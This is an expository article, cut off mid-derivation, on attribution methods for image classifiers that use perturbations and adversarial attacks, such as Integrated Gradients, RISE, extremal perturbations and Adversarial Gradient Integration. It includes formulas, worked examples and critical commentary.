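# Attribution by Adversarial Attack: Explaining Image Classifiers and Image–Text Models

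## What is feature attribution, and why would anyone use an adversarial attack to compute it?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input feature (a pixel, a patch of an image, a word) a number for how much it mattered to that output. The numbers for an image form an attribution map, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap over the picture. Attack-based attribution methods compute these numbers by perturbing the input until the output changes and crediting the features responsible. Some of them use techniques from adversarial attacks, which are small, computed changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer.

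### Classifiers, gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class probabilities. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, which give its red, green and blue intensities. The network turns this list into one score per class, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, choose among 1,000 classes. Below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the $i$-th number in it, and $f(x)$ is the output for the class being explained.

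The gradient of $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ rises slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to explain a classifier's output, by analogy with linear models. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how important pixel $i$ is. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to a given image it behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. Their saliency map therefore shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. They also interpreted the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score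 most, which is close to a description of an adversarial attack.

The gradient fails as a measure of a feature's importance where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the saliency map assigns no importance to the only feature, although that feature produced the whole output. This is called the saturation problem, and it also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the Inception V4 classifier's output for the correct class as a photograph brightens from black to its normal intensity. The output rises sharply early on and then barely changes. The saliency map uses the gradient at normal intensity, after most of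 the rise has already happened.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to collect gradients all the way along instead of at the end. Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), needs a baseline input $x'$, a reference meant to represent the absence of any signal; for images they used a black picture. IG moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled:

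$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the feature changes by 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying the two gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

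They defended the method with axioms because they had given up on experiments as a way of choosing between methods. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up three things: a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model, and artefacts of tampering with the data. The first axiom is sensitivity. If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution (the plain gradient breaks this rule in the example above), and a feature on which the function does not depend at all must receive zero. Implementation invariance requires that two networks which return the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their insides are arranged. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output:

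$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness implies the first half of sensitivity, because if only one feature differs, its attribution must equal the entire change in the output. It also gives a practical way to check the computation, since attributions that do not add up to that change show that the sum used to compute them needs more points.

None of this determines how features share the credit. Suppose $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always smaller, so IG gives it the full 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Shapley–Shubik, an older rule from economics that averages over every order of switching the features on, gives each of them one half. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". They prove that, among methods that integrate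 gradients along a single path, only IG always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that uniqueness results like this one fix the class of methods and the path in advance. These results also hold for any baseline, so the analyst must still choose one.

### The baseline problem

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ causes the problem. If the baseline and pixel $i$ are both black, the factor is zero, so the pixel gets no credit regardless of the gradients. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, IG's map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves the black parts of the whale dark. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports the same failure for dark objects in general and suggests that no single baseline may suit all inputs.

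Changing the baseline's colour doesn't solve the problem, because a white baseline gives white pixels zero attribution. A blurred copy of the photograph looks to a person like missing information, but smooth regions barely change when blurred, so the map is biased towards fine detail. A baseline of random noise will match some pixels by chance. Moving every pixel as far as possible from its actual value avoids these zeros, but the resulting baseline contains a lot of information about the picture, when it should contain none. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines drawn from a distribution, usually the data themselves. This makes the result more stable, but somebody still has to choose the distribution.

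The choice of baseline affects IG's measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet pictures with the ResNet18 classifier. The quality score (higher is better) was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. The paper promotes a competing method, which is a reason to look for instability in IG, but it is hard to dismiss a score that nearly doubles when only the baseline changes.

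Advice on choosing a baseline is contradictory. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted one that shows no objects and gives a near-zero output. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the near-zero condition because an object detector outputs box coordinates, which a black image does not bring near zero. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's top class changes, because the network favours no class only there. They tested this only on synthetic data.

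Work in medical imaging has proposed using a contrasting case as the baseline instead of a blank. To explain why a model finds tumour in a pathology slide, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baseline from slides without tumour. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers an ideal counterfactual, a version of the same input that gets a neutral prediction and differs only in the features that cause the original prediction. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero for every unchanged feature, so all the attribution goes to the causes. Such a baseline is hard to obtain for an arbitrary photograph, but an adversarial attack offers a way to generate one.

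### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by optimisation, to change a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, in which the GoogLeNet classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value is changed by .007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person.

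Their explanation is that many small changes add up. Suppose a score is linear with $n$ weights of average size $m$, and an attacker shifts every input value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even though no single value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With 150,528 values, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 and an average weight size of, say, 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are built from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

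The argument leads directly to an attack. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss, which is large when the network gives class $y$ a low probability. An untargeted attack only wants the correct class $y$ to lose, so it climbs the loss for $y$. A targeted attack wants a particular wrong class $t$ to win, so it descends the loss for $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

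$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

This is the signed-gradient step. It uses only the sign of each partial derivative, so every input value moves up or down by the same amount. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) emphasizes that the one-step attack is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest change that would work.

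Several small steps work better than one large one, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack for testing robustness, repeats the signed-gradient step with a small step size $\eta$:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

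After each step, the projection $\Pi$ brings any value that differs from the original image by more than $\varepsilon$ back within that limit. The steps form a short, usually crooked path of images that starts at the original and, if the attack succeeds, ends at an image the network puts in another class.

### An attack in place of a baseline

IG needs a reference input with a different output, and an attack produces one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, explain that if the baseline always changes the model's output, attribution amounts to finding the features that change the decision, which are the same features an attack searches for. The simplest approach keeps IG's formula and changes only the baseline. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look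 Normal*, do this with Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which integrates along a straight line to the input from the nearest adversarial example they can find. Pan, Li and Zhu, in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, instead integrate along the path the attack takes.

Using an adversarial example as the baseline instead of a black image addresses the black-pixel problem fairly directly. A signed-gradient step moves dark pixels as far as bright ones, so $(x_i - x'_i)$ no longer vanishes for a whole colour. The exception is a black pixel that the attack would darken, if the software keeps values within the valid range. The new baseline also handles saturation, since an attack cannot change the class without leaving the flat region. But it changes what the map explains. With a black baseline, IG divides up the rise in score from almost nothing to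 its present value, whereas with an adversarial baseline it divides up the difference in score between the photograph and a near-copy that the network classifies differently. Pan and colleagues welcome this change because, they argue, classifying an image means discriminating it from all the false classes.

It is less clear how much arbitrariness this removes. Pan and colleagues recommend adversarial examples because they are well defined and easy to find. They define the targeted example as the closest perturbed input that the network assigns to the target class. Finding the exact closest one is NP-hard for the piecewise-linear networks that Wang and colleagues study, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues run several attacks and keep the closest result they get in the time available. Mądry and colleagues' experiments suggest how much such results can vary.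 When they restarted PGD many times from random points around the same small images, the runs reached nearly equal losses at end points about as far apart as points picked at random. A baseline found this way depends on the attack, its starting point and its step size, so some of the analyst's discretion has moved from choosing a picture to choosing an algorithm.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, explicitly warned against adversarial baselines in 2017. A baseline image can score zero for "elephant" because of a tiny, carefully designed perturbation, and the attributions may then show artefacts of that perturbation instead of properties of the input. They therefore asked that a baseline contain no signal at all, as well as score low. Starting the attack from the image being explained doesn't remove this concern, because the baseline then differs from the input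 only by the attack's perturbation. Whether that perturbation reflects what the network normally relies on has to be tested.

### Two families of methods

Attack-based attribution covers two kinds of procedure that have little in common except that both change the input. Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image and credit the parts whose change affects the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early one, which covers portions of an image in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. These methods measure the effect of each change directly, and the simplest need no access to the network's internals. But they have to run the network many times, which takes a lot of computation, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues point out in *Robust Explainability* (2021). Attack-path methods follow the steps of an adversarial attack and accumulate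 the model's gradients along them. They need access to those gradients and give every pixel a value in a modest number of steps, but they don't test what happens when a particular region is removed. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients is closely related to the attack-path methods, but it uses the attack's end point and ignores the steps leading to it.

Both families were developed for classifiers, where a fixed list of classes defines what counts as a changed answer. Models such as CLIP, which score how well a text fits an image, pose a different problem because they have no such list and take text as well as an image as input.

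## How do perturbation methods find the parts of an image that matter?

Most perturbation methods hide part of an image and run the classifier again. They differ in how they choose what to hide and in what they put in its place.

### Occlusion

The occlusion method of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* moves a grey square across the image in regular steps and records the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives the attribution map, and the important regions are those where the square lowers the probability most. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowers the probability of "Pomeranian", and "tennis ball" becomes the top class. With the square in most other places, the top class stays "Pomeranian". In a photograph of a car, the classifier depended most on the wheel,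 although the strongest feature inside the network responded to the text on the car. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

Occlusion needs one run of the network for each position of the square. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used it as a comparison method with a 64-pixel square and steps of 8 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs. The square has a fixed size and hides only one place at a time, so occlusion can miss evidence that appears more than once. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one leaves the other in view, and the map may mark neither as important.

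### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, hides many places at once and chooses them at random. It multiplies the image by a random mask $M$, which is 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it blacks one out, and records the output. The attribution of pixel $i$ is the average output over the masks that keep it:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\,\big|\,M_i = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot M^{(k)}\big)\,M^{(k)}_i$$

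Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $N$ is the number of masks and $p$ is the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel. The map is therefore an average of the masks, weighted by the outputs.

For example, an image might have four regions (a dog's face, its body, a ball and some grass), with four masks that each keep two of them. The scores are invented.

| Mask | Regions kept | Score for "dog" |
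|---|---|---|
| 1 | face, body | 0.9 |
| 2 | face, ball | 0.7 |
| 3 | body, grass | 0.3 |
| 4 | ball, grass | 0.1 |

With $N = 4$ and $p = 0.5$, the formula adds the scores of the masks that keep a region and divides by 2. The face gets (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, the body 0.6, the ball 0.4 and the grass 0.2. Most of the ball's 0.4 comes from mask 2, which also happened to keep the face. Using thousands of masks averages out such coincidences. A region with no influence still ends up near the average score over all masks rather than zero, so only the differences within a map are meaningful.

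Petsiuk and colleagues fill a 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The grid has $2^{49}$ possible patterns, against $2^{50{,}176}$ if each pixel were drawn independently, so a sample covers them far better. Petsiuk and colleagues also warn that masking pixels independently may cause adversarial effects. The smooth enlargement produces values between 0 and 1, which dim pixels instead of hiding them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that one must ignore this step for $S_i$ to be exactly the mean output with pixel $i$ present.

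RISE needs only the network's output, so *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes it as applicable to any vision model. The output doesn't have to be a class probability. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a captioning model, with $f$ as the probability of the next word given the image and the words so far, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one street scene. On a photograph of sheep that a ResNet50 classifier had partly labelled "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

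### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of sampling masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best one. Their mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it completely. The replacement can be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Write $\Phi(x; m)$ for the resulting picture. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse:

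$$\min_{m}\;\; \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

The first term is the size penalty. Without it, the search could delete the whole picture. The weight $\lambda$ sets how far the score must fall to justify deleting one more pixel. The opposite version, called the "preservation game", looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is deleted. In both versions, gradient descent adjusts the whole mask at once, so the method can find two regions that matter jointly, which a single sliding square cannot. The method needs the network's gradients, even though the paper's title refers to "black boxes".

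The size penalty alone isn't enough, because this objective is much like that of an adversarial attack, which also tries to lower a class score while changing the image as little as possible. Suppose the mask has a separately adjustable value for each of 50,176 pixels, and the search moves half of the pixels 1% of the way towards a constant colour, choosing the half for which this lowers the score. This is equivalent to deleting about 251 whole pixels, so with $\lambda = 0.0001$ the penalty is 0.025. As the panda example showed, many tiny changes in well-chosen directions can greatly change a network's output, so a mask can lower the score by more than the penalty without hiding anything a person would notice.

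Fong and Vedaldi found that such searches have a strong tendency to produce artefacts, inputs that trigger odd behaviour in the network and almost never occur in normal use. In one case the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another it left a pole intact but added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the picture. The second mask used their standard penalty weights, but with a constant colour instead of blur. They settled on blur because constant colours and noise make it easier to create sharp contrasts.

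Their full objective adds a smoothness penalty and random jitter:

$$\min_{m}\;\; \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \|\nabla m_i\|^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\Phi(x_{\tau}; m)\big)\Big]$$

In the second term, $\nabla m_i$ is the difference between neighbouring mask values, so the term penalises ragged masks more than smooth ones. It has little effect on fine ripples, because with $\beta = 3$, the setting used, it penalises a jump of 0.5 between neighbours 125,000 times as much as a ripple of 0.01. The method also optimises a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarges it, which probably prevents much of the fine rippling. In the third term, $x_\tau$ is the image shifted at random by a few pixels. The mask has to work on average over these shifts, so a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions fails.

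To check that the finished masks had found evidence, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, turned them into on-or-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with all three kinds of fill-in. The class scores still fell quickly, even with the two kinds that the optimisation had not used. An adversarial pattern would probably have stopped working after these changes. The masks also revealed a shortcut the classifier had learned. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. The training pictures they looked at for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

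These precautions suppress the effect that attack-path methods exploit. Pan and colleagues follow the adversarial gradient on purpose, whereas Fong and Vedaldi treat a mask that follows it as a failed explanation. Fong and Vedaldi concede that artefacts are informative about part of the network's behaviour, but object that artefacts don't describe how the network handles ordinary pictures.

### Extremal perturbations

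The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ create a problem of their own. They trade a class score against an area and a degree of raggedness, three quantities with no common unit, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the mask of exactly that size that gives the highest score when everything outside it is blurred:

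$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_i m_i = a n} f\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of masks that cannot change faster from pixel to pixel than a fixed smoothing kernel allows. To hold the area constant, the algorithm sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a list in which a fraction $a$ are ones and the rest zeros. This penalty also has a weight, but one so large that its exact value hardly matters. The algorithm repeats the search for several areas and reports the extremal perturbation, which is the smallest mask that scores at least as high as the whole picture.

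The method can in principle show that no smaller region would be enough, but only for smooth masks, with blur as the fill-in, and at the handful of areas tried. Gradient descent may also miss a better mask. The series of masks still shows which part of an object is selected first. At 5% of the image area, the mask covers the fretboard of a banjo or a tusk of an elephant. On 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rose steadily with area until it reached that of the full image. For a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. The rest of the image may have counted against the class, or the blur may have raised the score.

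Fong and colleagues compared their optimised masks with RISE's random masks in the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lands on the labelled object. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the optimised masks scored 51.5% against RISE's 50.8% with the VGG16 network, and 56.5% against 54.7% with ResNet50, a gain of one or two points. Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations with their gradients in a single backward pass, beat both. But the pointing game measures agreement with human labels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a classifier recognises a car by the road under it, a correct explanation will lose points.

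### Reading importance from an attack

Another group of methods runs an attack and then examines how it changed the image. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama and Tseng, 2021) presents one such method, AXAI. It runs an untargeted PGD attack, subtracts the original image from the result, and keeps the pixels that changed most, those in the top and bottom 15% of the range from strongest darkening to strongest brightening. A standard algorithm divides the image into segments of similar colour, and AXAI displays the segments with the highest density of these pixels. The attack's steps must be proportional to the gradient, because a single signed-gradient step would change every pixel by the same amount and leave no way to pick out those that changed most.

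They tested the 15% cut-off by repeating the attack on selected pixels only. With a ResNet34 classifier on ImageNet, attacking the outer 30% of pixels cut accuracy to 7%, while attacking the middle 70% left it at 88%. This doesn't show that the network relied on the outer pixels to recognise the object. The attack changes pixels in proportion to their gradients, so the most-changed pixels are the ones where further small changes should do most harm. Blurring the chosen segments tests the network's reliance on them more directly, and Rahnama and Tseng describe doing so for a photograph of a convertible. The attack had concentrated on the doors and changed the label to "sports car", and blurring the doors had the same effect. Their other comparisons with rival methods rest largely on example pictures.

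An explanation based on an adversarial attack depends on the classifier's list of classes. An untargeted attack tends to push an image into the nearest class. If the only classes are cat and dog, an attack on a photograph of a beagle has to change the prediction to cat, but if the classes include breeds, it can stop at golden retriever. The pixels that matter can therefore differ even though the photograph is the same.

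Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure how large an attack must be, instead of where it lands. For a set of pixels $S$, they define Robustness-$S$ as the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the predicted class $y$ while leaving every pixel outside $S$ untouched:

$$\varepsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the class of } x + \delta \text{ is not } y \text{, and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

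If $S$ holds the important pixels, a small perturbation inside $S$ should be enough to change the prediction, while a perturbation outside $S$ should need to be large. Finding the exact minimum size is as hard as finding the closest adversarial example, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with PGD, which can overestimate it but never underestimate it. Their method, Greedy-AS, builds $S$ in steps. Each step attacks many random sets of pixels, uses a linear regression to estimate how much each pixel contributes on average, and adds the pixels with the highest estimates to $S$. This finds pixels that matter only in combination.

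On 100 ImageNet pictures, attacks restricted to the pixels outside the chosen set had to be largest when Greedy-AS ranked the pixels. Their size, averaged over set sizes as an area under a curve, was 31.6 for Greedy-AS, 27.1 for the plain gradient, 26.0 for Integrated Gradients and 18.0 for a random ranking. When the attack could change only the chosen pixels, where lower is better, the figures were 44.0, 45.5, 46.3 and 56.1, in the same order. Greedy-AS's lead is unsurprising because it optimises this measure directly, and its lead over the plain gradient is small in the second test. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the gradient's good results to its having no baseline, but a simpler reason may be that PGD itself follows the gradient.

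The method's clearest advantage appears on handwritten digits, which are white strokes on black. Blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so occlusion with black can never show that the background matters. Greedy-AS can mark background pixels as important. To explain why a 7 is not a 9, it marks the empty area at the upper left, where extra white would close the loop, and for 7 against 2 it marks the lower right, where a 2 has its base. On photographs, artefacts are again a concern. When SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley's rule for sharing credit, beat Greedy-AS on the ImageNet deletion score, Hsieh and colleagues suspected that SHAP had found adversarial artefacts. Greedy-AS is open to the same suspicion because it looks for the pixels most vulnerable to attack, and they defend it on the grounds that its maps look meaningful.

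### What the methods cost

| Method | Needs from the network | Work per image | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | output | 441 runs at the settings above | grey or random pixels |
| RISE | output | 4,000 runs (VGG16) or 8,000 (ResNet50) | black |
| Meaningful perturbation | output and gradients | 300 optimisation steps | usually blur |
| Extremal perturbations | output and gradients | 1,600 steps for each of six areas | blur |
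| AXAI | gradients | 20 attack steps | none |
| Greedy-AS | output and gradients | a complete attack for every pixel set tried | none |

Even with thousands of masks, RISE sometimes gives noisy maps, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. AXAI is the fastest method. Rahnama and Tseng timed it at 1.7 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 3.8 seconds for a gradient-based version of SHAP and 5.8 seconds for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image.

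The choice of fill-in raises the same problem as the choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients. Hsieh and colleagues note that black is biased against dark objects. A plain fill-in can also add evidence. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier may label an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background "balloon". Blur avoids hard edges but often removes too little, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

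AXAI and Greedy-AS need no fill-in, but like the other methods, they use altered images that may not resemble the network's training data. When grey squares cover half a photograph, the network's response reflects both the lost evidence and the strangeness of the input, since its training pictures contained no such squares. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) extends this objection to several robustness-based methods, including that of Hsieh and colleagues, because their altered inputs are not guaranteed to resemble the training data either. An adversarial example may look like an ordinary photograph to a person, but it also fits Fong and Vedaldi's description of an artefact, an input that the network would almost never meet in normal use.

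## How does an attack become an attribution map?

At each step of an attack, the attacker computes a gradient to decide where to move next. AXAI and Greedy-AS use these gradients only for that purpose, but attack-path methods also add them up along the attack's path, much as IG adds up gradients along a straight line.

The formula is IG's, with a curve in place of the line. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path of images that runs from a reference image at $\alpha = 0$ to the photograph at $\alpha = 1$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

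$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at the current image, and the second is how fast that feature is moving. Their product is the rate at which the feature's movement changes the output. On a straight line, every feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula becomes IG again.

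### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan and colleagues call their method Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI). Let $y$ be the class to explain and $f_y(x)$ its probability. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a false class $t$ at random.
2. At the current image, compute the gradients of both $f_t$ and $f_y$.
3. Take a signed-gradient step towards the false class, $d_i = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial f_t/\partial x_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
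4. Multiply each feature's slope for the class $y$ by its movement $d_i$, and subtract the product from that feature's attribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network's top class is $t$, or until the attack has used up its allowance of steps.
6. Do all of this again for other false classes and add up the maps.

For one false class, the result is

$$\mathrm{AGI}^{(t)}_i = -\sum_k \frac{\partial f_y(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\;\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f_t(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

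The attack changes the image using the gradient of the false class, and the gradient of the class $y$ determines how much each change adds to the attribution. The minus sign is needed because the attack runs from the photograph to the adversarial example, while the integral runs in the opposite direction. When changing a pixel lowers the probability of $y$, the minus sign makes that change's contribution to the pixel's attribution positive.

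Pan and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 and 20 of ImageNet's 999 false classes, chosen at random. They allowed 20 steps for the InceptionV3 classifier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step is about seven times as large as the change that turned the panda into a gibbon. The printed algorithm omits PGD's projection, so only the number of steps limits how far the image can move. If the attack runs out of steps before the network assigns the image to $t$, the algorithm still adds that path's attributions to the total.

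### Where the false classes come from

The reason for attacking towards false classes is a simple identity. The class probabilities add up to one at every image, so their sum never changes and its gradient is zero:

$$\sum_c f_c(x) = 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_c \nabla f_c(x) = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \nabla f_y(x) = -\sum_{t \neq y} \nabla f_t(x)$$

Any change that raises the probability of "koala" must lower the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. Pan and colleagues therefore view classification as discrimination between classes. AGI for one false class shows what separates the image from that class, and they expect the sum over all false classes to match IG.

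They assume this last part without proving it. The identity holds at a single image, but each attack leads to different images with different gradients. Their relation, $\sum_t \mathrm{AGI}^{(t)} \sim -\mathrm{IG}$, also has a minus sign that conflicts with their own definition. AGI's attributions for one false class sum to the fall in $f_y$ during the attack, which is normally positive, and IG's sum is normally positive too. Even without the minus sign, the two can match only up to scale. If 20 attacks each lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, AGI's attributions sum to 16, while IG's can't sum to more than 1.

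Pan and colleagues justify using 20 classes instead of 999 by arguing that many of the separations overlap, since what distinguishes a Labrador from a cat also distinguishes a shepherd dog from a cat. But they also show one picture in which the choice of class matters. The map for "koala" against "toilet tissue" highlights only the animal, while the map against "polecat" also highlights the tree trunk. They suggest this is because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by hiding the trunk.

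Pan and colleagues follow the attack's curve because a straight line between two images is not the shortest path in the classifier's feature space. The network's second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of learned features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer computes class scores as weighted sums of these features. Each score's gradient with respect to the features is therefore constant, and following it traces a straight line in feature space. Pan and colleagues say that backpropagation then gives the corresponding curve in pixel space.

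This doesn't follow in general. Let $J$ be the matrix of the features' partial derivatives with respect to the pixels, and $w$ the last layer's weights for the false class. The gradient in pixel space is $J^\top w$. A small step along it changes the features in the direction $JJ^\top w$, which usually differs from $w$. Taking only the signs of the gradient changes the direction again. The network does determine the attack's path, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one, but there is no reason to think it is the shortest path in feature space.

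### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let the probability of the class to explain be

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(2a - b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

so that raising $a$ helps the class and raising $b$ hurts it. The other class has probability $1 - p$. The input is $(1, 1)$, where $p = 0.731$, and the step size is 0.2. To favour the other class, the attack lowers $a$ and raises $b$.

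| | $(a, b)$ | $p$ | Slopes of $p$ | Movement | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.731 | 0.393, −0.197 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Step 2 | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.599 | 0.481, −0.240 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| End | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.450 | | | 0.175 | 0.087 |

After two steps, $p$ is below one half and the prediction has flipped. The attributions add up to 0.262, but $p$ fell by 0.281. The sum is too low because AGI uses the slope at the start of each step for the whole step. Here the slopes get steeper as $p$ approaches one half, so the starting slope is always too small. With a step size of 0.1, the attack takes four steps to reach the same end point and the attributions add up to 0.272, which cuts the shortfall from 6.7% to 3.0%.

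IG with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives 0.462 to $a$ and −0.231 to $b$. These add up to 0.231, the rise in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.731. No single scaling factor, positive or negative, turns AGI's two numbers into IG's. The example has only one false class, so AGI's sum over false classes is already complete, and the assumed match with IG still fails.

### The lost minus sign

AGI and IG disagree about the sign of $b$, and with two classes AGI could never have given it a negative value. Pan and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their algorithm in a few lines. With two classes $f_t = 1 - f_y$, so the two gradients are exact opposites. The attack moves feature $i$ by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial f_y/\partial x_i)$, and the credit for one step is

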